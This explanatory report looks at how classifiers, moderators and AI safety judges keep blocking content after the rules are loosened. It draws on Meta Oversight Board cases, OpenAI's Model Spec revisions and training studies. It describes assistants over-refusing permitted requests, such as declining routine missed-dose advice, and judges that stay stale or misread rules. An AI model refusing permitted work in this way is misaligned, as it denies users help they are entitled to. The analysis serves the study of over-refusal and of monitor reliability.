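Adding a drug to a dog's list seems to be much quicker. US Customs and Border Protection began training its dogs to detect fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, in 2017, though it first had to develop procedures for handling the drug safely. The director of its dog academy said that a dog takes three days on average to learn a new scent, according to KSL's *America's front line against fentanyl is a golden retriever named Goose*. In 2025, Idaho's state police added fentanyl as a fifth odour for their seven drug dogs and kept cannabis on the list. A handler said that dogs typically learn a new scent in less than a week, according to the Idaho State Police's *ISP K-9s certified in new scent as ongoing effort to fight fentanyl*.

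New odours don't seem to displace old ones. Waggoner and colleagues taught dogs up to 40 odours over 16 months, with little or no loss of the earlier ones. No study in this literature directly compares adding an odour with removing one, and the training times are estimates from people who work with dogs. Still, the few days needed to add an odour are far less than the month of retraining and daily upkeep needed to remove one.

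The two changes also require different kinds of proof. A trainer can test for fentanyl by hiding a sample and seeing whether the dog finds it. To show that a dog no longer alerts to cannabis, the trainer has to show that it reliably ignores the drug, and keep checking for as long as the dog works. Adding fentanyl also doesn't change what an alert means wherever every drug on the list is illegal, so the handler doesn't need to know which one the dog has smelled.

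## Allowed posts that Facebook kept removing

When states legalised cannabis, police forces knew their drug dogs were out of date because the change in the law was public. But mistaken blocks can also continue for years without the people in charge noticing. In 2021 and 2022, the Oversight Board decided two cases in which Meta had kept removing posts that its own rules allowed.

In the first case, Meta wrote an exception to a rule and then lost it, so its human reviewers kept enforcing the rule without the exception. In the second, reviewers added a harmless image to a list of banned images, and software removed the copies, although the rules had never forbidden the image. Neither case is a clear example of loosening a rule, and the Board didn't trace either error to a trained model. But both errors caused Facebook to keep removing allowed posts, as an out-of-date judge does after a rule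 is loosened, and Meta's answers to the Board show what evidence the errors left.

### The exception that Meta lost

Abdullah Öcalan helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the United States, the European Union and Turkey classify as terrorist. He has been in prison on the Turkish island of Imrali since 1999. Meta lists Öcalan and the PKK as dangerous and removes posts that it believes support them. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, Meta wrote internal guidance in 2017 that allowed users to discuss the conditions in which a listed person was held. International concern about Öcalan's imprisonment was part of the reason.

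In 2018 Meta switched its moderators to a new review system and failed to transfer the guidance. It also hadn't shared the guidance with everyone on the team that writes its rules. A copy remained in a training annex, but moderators would have had trouble finding it during a normal review. The public rules didn't mention the exception.

On 25 January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and urged people to discuss ending his isolation. The user suggested actions including hunger strikes, reading groups and memes, but did not call for Öcalan's release, mention the PKK or endorse violence. Meta's automated system flagged the post, and on 12 February a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. When the user appealed, Meta replied that it couldn't review the decision because COVID-19 had reduced its capacity. A second moderator reviewed the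 post anyway and made the same decision.

The user then appealed to the Board, which selected the case on 20 April. While preparing its explanation for the Board, Meta found the missing guidance, and it restored the post on 23 April. By then the exception had been out of use for about three years. Meta still hadn't reinstated the guidance for moderators by 29 June. On 6 August, it said it had started training reviewers and would have the guidance fully in place within two weeks.

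### Why Meta didn't notice

The second moderator also missed the error, presumably because both moderators were working from the same incomplete instructions. If other appeals about prison conditions went the same way, few would have succeeded, and Meta could have mistaken the low success rate for a sign of accurate enforcement. Appeals can show that a judge is out of date only if the people deciding them apply the current rules.

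Users couldn't point out the mistake because they didn't know the exception existed. The Oversight Board blamed Meta for removing anything that looked like support while keeping important exceptions secret. The Board thought the error might never have been discovered without this user's appeal.

Meta's statistics didn't help either, because it didn't measure error rates for the individual rules about dangerous people and organisations, or for exceptions that appeared only in internal guidance. Its labels were too broad to isolate the problem, as they were for Holocaust denial. Meta told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to work out how many posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. It had separate error rates for moderators and automation but refused to share them with the Board.

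The Board also held that the post should have stayed up even without the exception, because encouraging people to discuss solitary confinement is not support for the PKK. If the Board is right, the moderators misread the general rule and also missed the exception, so the lost guidance explains only part of the error.

### Whether the classifiers learned the error

The Board was concerned that the moderators' mistakes had affected Meta's classifiers. It asked Meta to check the classifiers, remove any training examples that came from failures to apply the 2017 guidance, and add new examples that reflected the guidance.

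Meta declined, saying that the missing guidance hadn't affected its automated systems. Moderators answer guiding questions about each post, and their answers determine what happens to the post and help train the classifiers. The missing guidance was in the additional material that helps moderators interpret the questions, not in the questions themselves, so Meta concluded that no training data had come directly from it.

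That doesn't answer the Board's concern, because guidance can change how a moderator answers a question without being part of the question. If a moderator who lacks the guidance wrongly records that a post supports a terrorist, that answer can still become a training example. There may have been too few such answers to matter, but Meta's response included no test of the classifiers.

If the classifiers did learn from these verdicts, restoring the guidance would have corrected the moderators but not the classifiers, which would have kept flagging posts that the exception allowed. The automatic flag on the Öcalan post fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because an up-to-date classifier might also flag a picture of a listed person for a human to check.

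### How an image bank repeats one verdict

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. The cartoon imitated the national police crest but showed three officers with batons apparently beating a person on the ground, above words Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta's software removed the comment in January 2022. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), it had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it.

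The software removed the cartoon because it matched an entry in a "Media Matching Service bank", a collection of images that reviewers have already judged. When reviewers add an image to a bank, the software converts it into a string of data called a hash, then looks for other images that match. Each bank covers a set of rules or a section of one, in this case the ban on criminal organisations. Meta decides what the software does with a match, such as deleting it, adding a warning screen or leaving it alone. A bank can check new uploads alone or older posts too, which would explain how a comment from 2020 could be removed in 2022.

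People judge an image once, when they add it to an image bank. After that, the software checks only whether other images match it, not whether the original verdict was right, so it can repeat a mistake until somebody removes the entry. This differs from a learned judge, which uses past verdicts to predict new ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, drew the same distinction in its comment on the case, saying that the bank appeared to store known content rather than detect new examples.

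To prevent mistakes, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this bank, but the cartoon got in anyway, and the Board doesn't explain how. Even if every entry were correct when it was added, later rule changes could make the bank outdated. If Meta started to allow a kind of image that it used to forbid, the software would keep removing the banked examples until someone reviewed them again, and retraining the company's classifiers would not change those entries. If Meta banned a new kind of image, the software would miss those images until reviewers found them and added them to the bank.

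### 210 successful appeals

Users appealed against 215 removals of the cartoon, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the image in the bank, so the software could still remove the next copy. Meta rejected the appeal in the Board's case, deciding that the cartoon broke its rules on violence and incitement instead. The problem reached the Board through one of the few failed appeals because the users who won had no removal left to challenge.

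Meta had a system to detect banked images with many successful appeals, and it was active for this bank. Around the time Meta removed the comment, the system alerted an engineering team. A month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the bank entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for reviewing it, and Meta didn't indicate when it would have acted.

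After the Board selected the case, Meta removed the cartoon from the bank, restored the other copies, and reversed the penalties on the affected accounts. The Board considered the total number of removals significant even for a company of Meta's size. Meta spent a long time verifying the figure, then barred the Board from disclosing it, arguing that it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the banks.

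The success rate of appeals is normally a poor estimate of how many removals were wrong, because users may appeal mainly when they have a strong case. These appeals were better evidence than most because they all concerned the same image. Reviewers decided that the cartoon was allowed in 210 of them and not allowed in five. A caption could make one copy unacceptable, but that wouldn't explain why reviewers cleared nearly all the others.

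The pattern is obvious only when someone groups the appeals by image. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 other appeals in the same period and 20,000 succeed. Adding the cartoon's 215 appeals raises the overall success rate from 20% to 20.2%. Counting appeals without checking their outcomes can also mislead. Meta's *Appealed content* gives the example of a spam attack, which leads to more removals and so to more appeals, even if the company makes no more mistakes than usual.

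Wrongly removed posts are harder to group when a classifier removed them. Copies of the cartoon match the same entry, but posts about a prisoner's treatment can use different words and pictures. To find a pattern among those posts, reviewers would have to record which rule or exception decided each appeal.

### What Meta changed

After the Öcalan decision, Meta searched its internal guidance for other lost rules. Meta (2022) reported in a quarterly update that reviewers were applying all its established rules correctly. It said it had found and fixed two pieces of outdated guidance in training materials, but believed they had little or no effect on decisions because newer guidance covered the same topics in more detail.

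In December 2021, Meta also changed its public rules to say that users may discuss the human rights of people it lists as dangerous, provided the post doesn't praise or support them. Users whose posts Meta wrongly removes can now cite that exception. The Board had also asked Meta to publish separate error rates for its rules on "praise" and "support", broken down by region and language, but Meta decided not to.

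The cartoon case led to changes in how Meta handles successful appeals. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams were using and others were expected to adopt. It pauses action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a large enough share of the total, so that people can review the posts again. Staff can then move an acceptable image to an "ignore" bank so that the software doesn't wrongly remove it in future. For some established banks, teams identify images with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

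Meta could not introduce these changes everywhere at once because no single team ran all the banks, and it expected each bank to keep its own deadline for reviewing suspect entries. It refused to publish error rates for wrongly banked images, arguing that the figures could confuse people because a later stage of enforcement might correct an earlier mistake. That can happen, but in the cartoon case the later stage corrected individual posts without fixing the source of the error.

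In June 2025, the Oversight Board credited Meta in *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* with creating a system after the cartoon case to detect "spikes" in wrongful removals. The Board wanted a similar system for symbols that Meta associates with hate groups, some of which also have harmless uses. Meta replied in its own *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that the system already covered symbols in its banks for dangerous organisations. The system detects increases in matches with acceptable posts, and staff then decide whether to remove the matching entry from the bank. Meta had also told the Board that it had not completed a systematic audit of two of its three lists of symbols, so it could not be sure that every symbol on them still belonged there.

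Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated in June 2026, lists reassessing images with many successful appeals as complete. But the recommendation to set and meet time limits for removing mistaken entries was still in progress more than three and a half years after the decision.

A working circuit breaker would probably have stopped the removals of the cartoon, because reviewers kept finding it acceptable. It would have been far less likely to recover the lost exception, because both moderators who reviewed the Öcalan post thought it broke the rules, so their decisions would not have triggered an alert.

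## AI assistants that keep refusing after their guidelines are relaxed

Companies that build AI assistants write guidelines about which requests to refuse. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a first draft of its guidelines, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. If a revision allows something that the assistant was previously trained to refuse, the assistant may go on refusing it, much as Facebook's software went on removing the Colombian police cartoon. Meta could fix that error by deleting one entry from an image bank. An assistant has no such entry, because training built the reward model's standards into the assistant's own behaviour.

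### What OpenAI relaxed

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) ruled out content that would be inappropriate in a professional setting, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The assistant could still help with scientific and creative work that met this standard.

The main relaxation came on 12 February 2025. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows erotica and extreme gore in scientific, historical, news, creative or other appropriate contexts. Sexual content involving minors became the only category with no exceptions. OpenAI also changed the default for requests that its rules don't mention. The 2024 list of rules was openly incomplete, so an assistant could refuse for reasons that weren't on it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company meant the new list to cover every reason to refuse.

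The same revision tightened other rules, so nobody could describe it as simply looser.

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica and extreme gore | Forbidden if unsuitable for work | Allowed in appropriate contexts | Loosening |
| Translating or editing text the user supplies | Never refuse | Refuse if it is sexual content involving minors | Tightening |
| Information that is easy to find online | Provide it by default | No such default, and no detailed steps for illicit or harmful activities | Tightening |
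| Political messages that manipulate a specific person or group | No specific rule | Forbidden | Tightening |

The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a narrower rule on illegal activity. The 2024 rule barred the assistant from promoting, facilitating or engaging in it, while the 2025 rule on obeying the law covers only engaging in it. But OpenAI kept the ban on facilitating illicit behaviour under a separate heading, so the narrower rule can't have made many requests acceptable.

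Even the relaxed rule on erotica doesn't require the assistant to write any. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a "steamy" story about two people having sex on a train. OpenAI counts both a refusal and a story without explicit detail as compliant, but an explicit story breaks the rules. Refusing this request is therefore not over-refusal, which means refusing a request that, under its own guidelines, the assistant should answer. A reward model that penalised the non-explicit story would be wrong under the new rules, but an audit of the assistant's refusals would miss the error because every refusal would be acceptable.

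Most later updates added safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October 2025 the company extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should not take part in sexualised or violent role-play with them. The right answer to the same request can now depend on the user's age, which the request may not reveal, just as a drug-detection dog can't smell whether cannabis belongs to someone old enough to own it legally.

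In September 2025, OpenAI also replaced its refusal style with "safe completion", in which the assistant gives whatever help it safely can instead of refusing outright. This could reduce refusals even if the guidelines allowed no new kinds of request, so refusal rates from before and after that date are hard to compare.

Other companies' published rules are less useful as a standard for counting wrong refusals. Anthropic's looser rules on political content, for example, are part of a policy about how people may use Claude. That policy can't be used as a standard because it doesn't list the political requests Claude should answer.

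### Whether the models followed

Alongside the February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI published its first results on how well its models followed it, using difficult test prompts written with both models and human experts. It reported that its models did significantly better than its best system of May 2024, but gave no figures. It thought better training explained most of the improvement, but changes to the rules might explain some of it.

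OpenAI published more detailed results in March 2026 with *Model Spec Evals*, a test that covers as many of the guidelines as possible with a few examples each. According to the test's instructions, OpenAI collected 20 answers to each prompt. A grading model scored each answer five times, and OpenAI used the median. OpenAI reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%.

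These figures show that newer models generally follow the guidelines better, but each figure combines every kind of failure. An assistant loses marks both for giving dangerous instructions and for refusing a harmless request. If 2% of the prompts concerned newly allowed requests and a model refused all of them, its score would fall by only two percentage points.

The comparison also puts older models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI graded them by rules that it wrote after training them. GPT-4o could lose marks for a refusal that was correct when OpenAI trained it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls this effect small. OpenAI could measure it by grading the same answers under both the old and the new rules, then looking only at the answers whose grade changed.

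*SpecEval* (2025) checked whether models' answers, their verdicts as judges and the developer's written guidelines agree. A single check can reveal a mismatch, but it can't show whether a model changed after the developer revised the guidelines. A judge trained on the same old labels as the assistant might also approve the assistant's outdated refusals.

After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 that the company would allow erotica for adults, a user on OpenAI's community forum objected that ChatGPT still ruled out explicit content permanently. The complaint isn't evidence of an out-of-date judge, because Altman had announced a future change and ChatGPT could have been following the rules in force. Its claim that the ban was permanent isn't evidence either, because a model's predictions about its maker's future rules are unreliable.

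None of these results gives a refusal rate for the requests that OpenAI allowed in February 2025, so they don't show how quickly its models followed that change. Some delay was intentional, since OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It lists lagging training as one reason the two don't yet match. It also says that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, can't cover every situation, and can produce the right answers for reasons that fail in new situations. Any of these last three problems could make a model refuse too much even if every judge were up to date.

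Testing the model on requests that both versions of the Model Spec allow would help to tell the causes apart. Examples are translating a question about buying cannabis and telling a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods. A model that refuses these requests is not following either version. If it answers them but refuses equally sensitive requests that only the newer version allows, an outdated judge becomes a more likely explanation.

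### Where old rules can survive

Guidelines reach an assistant indirectly. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it intended the Model Spec to guide the researchers and data labellers who produce training examples. The labellers' judgments train a reward model, which then trains the assistant, and old rules can persist at every step.

The labellers may still be working from earlier instructions, as Meta's moderators did after the company lost its guidance on prisoners. The company may also keep the labels it collected under the earlier rules. If a labeller once preferred a refusal over a gory war scene, that comparison still trains the reward model to score the refusal higher, and new labels that favour the scene have to outweigh it. Even with corrected labels, the reward model's scores don't change until someone retrains it. A judge that reads the rules doesn't need retraining, but someone still has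 to update the rules it receives.

The way developers sort training prompts can also reflect outdated rules. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, divided prompts into a harmful set, where the model earned reward for a safe answer, and a harmless set, where it earned reward for a helpful one. If new rules allowed a request in the harmful set, the model would still earn no reward for helping with it until someone moved the prompt to the harmless set.

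The assistant itself retains what it learned, and developers often start the next round of training from an existing model. A company's release tests can also hold back a change. If they still count a refusal as correct, an assistant that follows the new rules will score worse than one that follows the old ones.

Refusals can also come from filters outside the model or from older models. OpenAI says that monitoring and other layers of its products also enforce rules, so a filter could block a request that the newest model would have answered. Older models may also remain in use. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to outside developers.

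OpenAI hadn't yet used the published 2024 Model Spec for training, although it had based parts of the text on documents it had used for training. The two versions therefore show how the company's stated rules changed, but are only a rough guide to what its reward models had learned.

### How a stale penalty changes the answers

An outdated reward model scores newly allowed answers too low. A short derivation shows how strongly this can affect an assistant.

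Suppose that r(y) is the score of an answer y, π(y) is the probability that the assistant gives it, and π_ref(y) is the probability under a reference model, usually an earlier version of the assistant. Training tries to maximise

average score − β × divergence from the reference model.

The divergence is the average, over the assistant's answers, of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour differs more. β determines how strongly training penalises the divergence.

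At the best possible balance, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) must have the same value, c, for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − c) / β).

For a request that the assistant can either answer (a) or refuse (b), dividing one probability by the other removes c:

π(a) / π(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

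If a stale reward model subtracts a penalty Δ from an answer's score, it multiplies the odds of answering by exp(−Δ/β). With Δ = 2 and β = 0.5, that factor is exp(−4), or about 0.018. An assistant that would otherwise answer half of these requests now answers about 1.8% of them.

In the following table, β stays at 0.5 and the penalty varies. The last column gives the chance that at least one of eight attempts at the same request is an answer rather than a refusal.

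| Penalty Δ | Requests answered | At least one answer in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The last column matters when developers try to correct the mistake. Kim and Kumar trained their model with a common method that samples eight responses to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all eight are refusals with the same score, the method has nothing to reinforce. With a past penalty of 2, this would happen for about 86% of the newly allowed prompts, even after developers had fixed the reward model.

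Removing the penalty may also not be enough if developers use the outdated assistant as the new reference model. That reference answers 1.8% of the requests, and a reward model that scores answers and refusals equally would leave the rate there. With β still at 0.5, the corrected reward model would have to score an answer two points higher than a refusal for the assistant to answer half the requests again. Developers could instead go back to a reference model from before the penalty, or train the assistant directly on examples of good answers.

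After a tightening, by contrast, the stale reward model has no penalty for the newly forbidden answers, so Δ is zero and the odds of giving them don't change. If the assistant receives 10,000 such requests a day and used to answer half, it will still give 5,000 forbidden answers a day. After a loosening with a penalty of 2, it would give only about 180 of the newly allowed answers a day, so anyone monitoring its output would see few examples.

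These numbers describe where training would end if it ran until nothing improved. Real training usually stops earlier, and developers often rescale scores along the way, so an assistant's refusal rate can't be read directly from Δ and β. Kim and Kumar used a β of only 0.001. At that value, the formula predicts that even a penalty of 0.005 would reduce the odds to less than 1% of their previous level, but a finite training run may never get close to that. The formula is more reliable for predicting that a penalty makes an answer rarer and that a missing penalty leaves it as common as before.

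### Over-refusal when the rules stay the same

Training can produce over-refusal without any change in the rules. In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a grader that scored each answer against a list of written criteria. After each training step, a second model reviewed the results and could edit the criteria. The researchers examined 1,200 of these reviews, from three training runs on science, medicine and following instructions.

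Over-refusal was the main problem in 63 (19%) of the 334 reviews whose main purpose was to correct bad behaviour. It was the main problem in 20 reviews during the first fifth of training and still in five during the last fifth, while excessive agreement with the user fell from 17 to one. The overall goals of training never changed, so these refusals can't have come from a judge enforcing rules its overseers had since relaxed. They came from criteria that rewarded caution too much.

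In one example, a user who had missed a dose of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, asked whether to double the next one. The model refused to advise on dosing and told the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. The standard advice is to take a missed dose when the patient remembers it, unless the next one is almost due, and never to double up.

The criteria gave 1 point for avoiding harmful advice and another for avoiding definite changes to a dose without enough context. They gave 0.75 for recommending a professional, 0.5 for cautious language and 0.75 for practical next steps. The refusal could earn 3.25 points by meeting every criterion except practical next steps. A helpful answer that the grader treated as a change to the dose would earn at most 3. The criteria already rewarded practical help, but refusing was still the safer way to score well.

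### What happened when a penalty on refusals was too broad

The obvious remedy is to penalise refusals. According to AMARIS's stored records, an earlier edit did this for refusals of all kinds. The model gave fewer generic refusals, but it later became too direct on dosing questions that were truly dangerous. Wu and colleagues give no figures for this, and the record is a model-written summary, so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it does.

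The derivation above suggests why it would. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmless questions and 99% of a set of dangerous ones. To remove wrong blocks, the developers add a penalty of 1 on every refusal. With β at 0.5, this divides the odds of refusing by about 7.4. The model then refuses only 12% of the harmless questions, but wrong passes rise from 1% to about 7% of the dangerous ones.

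AMARIS used its record of the failed edit to make a narrower one. The new criteria explicitly allowed widely accepted, low-risk advice about missed doses. They gave fewer points for cautious language and for recommending a professional, and 0.9 points for combining standard advice with warning signs that require medical care. They deducted 0.75 points only for refusing a clearly harmless request without offering useful next steps or a specific reason. Under the new weights, the original refusal would score 1.9 if it received that penalty, while a good answer could score 4.3.

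Keeping such records seems to have made the edits more consistent. Wu and colleagues counted how often the system reversed a change within eight steps, for instance by deleting a new criterion or moving its weight back. Across the three subjects, there were 118 reversals without the records and 75 with them. The drop doesn't show that the records prevented dangerous answers, since reversing a bad edit can be the right response.

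In the same experiments, a slightly outdated grader did little harm. To save time, AMARIS normally scored answers with criteria that could be one version old while it prepared the next version. Waiting for the latest criteria increased training time from about 80 to 146 hours and improved no benchmark score by more than 0.2 points. But most edits adjusted existing criteria, so the result is weak evidence about a grader that still treats something as forbidden after it has been allowed.

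### Training a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones

Kim and Kumar tried to reduce over-refusal by changing how a model reasons before it answers. They argued that reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. To test this, they gave four openly available models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored both the reasoning and the final answers. The models rarely explored harmful ideas in their reasoning, and when they did, their answers tended to become more harmful. These results support the claim that the models were poor at considering a dangerous interpretation and then setting it aside, but they don't measure over-refusal, because all the prompts were harmful.

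The SEAR method gives a model two rewards on harmful prompts, one for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards the model for being helpful. The idea is that a model that has worked out how a request could cause harm can better recognise when a request is harmless.

Training was stable when the researchers rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. When they instead added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on ordinary requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful.

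Kim and Kumar report that their 1.5-billion-parameter SEAR model achieved the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they tested. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method, TARS, and was more robust to adversarial attacks. It also better resisted attacks that insert harmful text into a model's reasoning.

SEAR would not by itself correct an outdated rule. The researchers scored safety with OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that rates text for several kinds of harm, and the training treated those ratings as correct. If the overseers later allowed something the service still rated harmful, SEAR would train the model to reason carefully about the request and then avoid the newly allowed answer.

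## Experiments that change the rule and keep the content fixed

In real deployments, the rules, the traffic and the judge's training often change together, so a rise in errors could have several causes. Researchers can separate these causes by testing a judge on the same posts or images under two versions of the rules. Only the verdicts on newly forbidden or newly allowed items should change.

### Four exemptions on Xiaohongshu

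The Xiaohongshu benchmark from Lu and colleagues consists of posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty professional moderators labelled each post as safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk. The rules then gained four exemptions, which covered sadness or frustration without hostility (such as regret over a lost relationship), constructive views (such as advice on resolving disputes), general legal or safety information, and factual statements about one person that didn't generalise to a whole gender. An exemption could only lower a post's risk level, so the change loosened the rules. It relabelled a fifth of the posts.

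Lu and colleagues tested several judges on 5,000 of the posts before and after the change. One was a general language model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled posts. They calculated precision and recall separately for each label. For the safe label, recall is the share of safe posts that the judge marks as safe, so it falls when the judge blocks safe posts. Precision is the share of posts marked safe that are safe, so it falls when the judge passes unsafe posts.

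| Judge | Recall on safe posts, before → after | Precision on safe posts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 85.0% → 67.5% | 78.1% → 66.7% |
| Model shown examples with their old labels | 72.2% → 62.1% | 71.5% → 64.2% |
| Llama Guard, used as released | 65.7% → 59.5% | 66.3% → 61.0% |
| Class-RAG | 85.3% → 69.3% | 81.0% → 68.2% |
| CaseLaw | 88.3% → 88.0% | 85.3% → 86.8% |

The fine-tuned model's recall fell by 17.5 points, as it would if the model kept blocking posts that the exemptions now allowed. But its precision also fell, and a stale judge can't cause that, because loosening the rules adds no wrong passes if the judge's verdicts stay the same.

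Two other judges show the same impossible result. One is Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model from Meta that the researchers used without further training. The other is a model that they showed similar posts with their old labels.

The number of posts that a judge marks as safe equals its recall times the number of truly safe posts, divided by its precision. If a judge's verdicts don't change, the number it marks as safe stays the same, so the growth in truly safe posts can be calculated from the judge's published scores before and after the rule change. That growth would be 7.5% for the fine-tuned model, 4.4% for the model with old examples, and 1.6% for Llama Guard. All three judged the same posts, so the real growth was the same for each, and at least two of them must have changed their verdicts after the rule changed.

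Lu and colleagues included the rules in the fine-tuned model's training examples, but they don't say whether they retrained it or gave it the new rules before the second test. If they did give it the new rules, it may have wrongly exempted some posts and failed to exempt others that qualified, which would lower both scores. The drop in recall therefore doesn't reliably measure what happens when a company doesn't update its judge.

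### Relabelling stored cases

CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues propose, keeps past verdicts outside the model by storing 40,000 posts with the labels that moderators gave them. When a new post arrives, one model picks out the phrases that matter most for risk and summarises the post's claim, topic and tone. A second model converts this summary into a list of numbers, which the system uses to find the 16 most similar stored posts. The new post gets the most common label among those that are similar enough to it. If none is similar enough, a person decides.

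After a rule change, moderators search the library for affected posts and correct their labels, without having to retrain either model. These corrections kept CaseLaw's scores on safe posts almost constant, and its average precision and recall across all four labels fell by less than two points.

Relabelling was easier in the experiment than it would be on a live platform, because moderators had already checked every post in the benchmark against the exemptions. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases needed a new label, and a live platform would first have to find them. Lu and colleagues suggest searching by keyword and by similarity to a few sample posts. Any case this search missed would keep counting as a vote for the old label, much as the Colombian police cartoon's entry in Meta's image bank kept triggering removals.

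Class-RAG also has an editable library, but a fine-tuned model makes the final decision. After the rule change, Class-RAG did little better than the ordinary fine-tuned model. If Lu and colleagues updated its library the way they updated CaseLaw's, the model's old training probably outweighed the corrected examples.

All four exemptions loosened the rules, so the study did not test tightening. Tightening could be harder for CaseLaw if the library holds few examples of what the new rules forbid. CaseLaw's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 64% with only 1,000 stored cases, compared with 84% with the full library.

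Past verdicts can guide a judge about as well as written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026) compared the two on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 achieved an F1 of 60% with the full written rules and 59% with examples of past verdicts, but using the examples cost roughly three times as much. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules, so the one-point difference means little. The rules also never changed, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better after a revision.

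### Deleting only the rule that applies

In principle, the owners of a judge that reads its rules can update it just by editing their text. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested in *LPG* whether this works when the rules are loosened. They took items that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list. Each item was now allowed, so the judge should have changed its verdict to safe.

When content no longer broke any rule on the list, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, stopped blocking it 64% of the time. A version that reasons step by step before answering did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to enforce rules written by its users, did so only 36% of the time.

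The rules still had some effect on DynaGuard. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list, all three models passed nearly everything. DynaGuard seems to need some rules before it blocks an item, but not necessarily the rule that the item breaks. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when the researchers reordered the rules without changing their wording.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training damaged DynaGuard's ability to follow the text. The result fits that explanation, but they ran this test on only one specialised model, which was twice the size of the other two. Some of the remaining rules may also have overlapped with the deleted one, which would have made a block reasonable.

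Majumdar and colleagues found a similar weakness in Llama Guard. On the random Bluesky posts, its F1 was 14%, while the general model Meta had built it from scored 44%. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full rules didn't close the gap. Training had fixed what it classified as unsafe, and new text did little to change that.

### From strict to lenient wording

A company can also loosen its rules by raising the threshold for a violation. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent behaved safely. They wrote a strict and a lenient version of the same rules, both covering the same risks. Where the strict version might say an agent "must not" do something, the lenient one would say it "should avoid" doing it. The lenient version also counted only clear and significant violations.

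The researchers then tested whether the judges reacted to edits that left the meaning unchanged. They reordered clauses, swapped words for synonyms, or moved exceptions from the middle of the text to a separate section at the start. Three people had to agree that each edit preserved the meaning. Since a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, the researchers ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between runs. A negative figure in the table means the edits changed fewer verdicts than repeating the original prompt did.

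| Judge | Verdicts changed by lenient rules | Changed by edits with the same meaning, above background | Changed by moving exceptions alone, above background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

The lenient rules changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, all but one from unsafe to safe. Even for Gemini-3-Flash, the real change had more than four times the effect of the cosmetic edits, so Weng and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that judges respond to both with "comparable strength". GPT-5.6-sol, the largest of the five, showed no effect of rewording beyond its background rate.

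The sensitivity to exceptions still matters when companies loosen a rule, because they often do so by adding an exception. Where they put the exception may affect how many wrong blocks remain. Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the rules, such as version numbers and notes about who had reviewed them. This changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A company that loosens a rule and records the revision in the same document could therefore accidentally make its judge slightly stricter.

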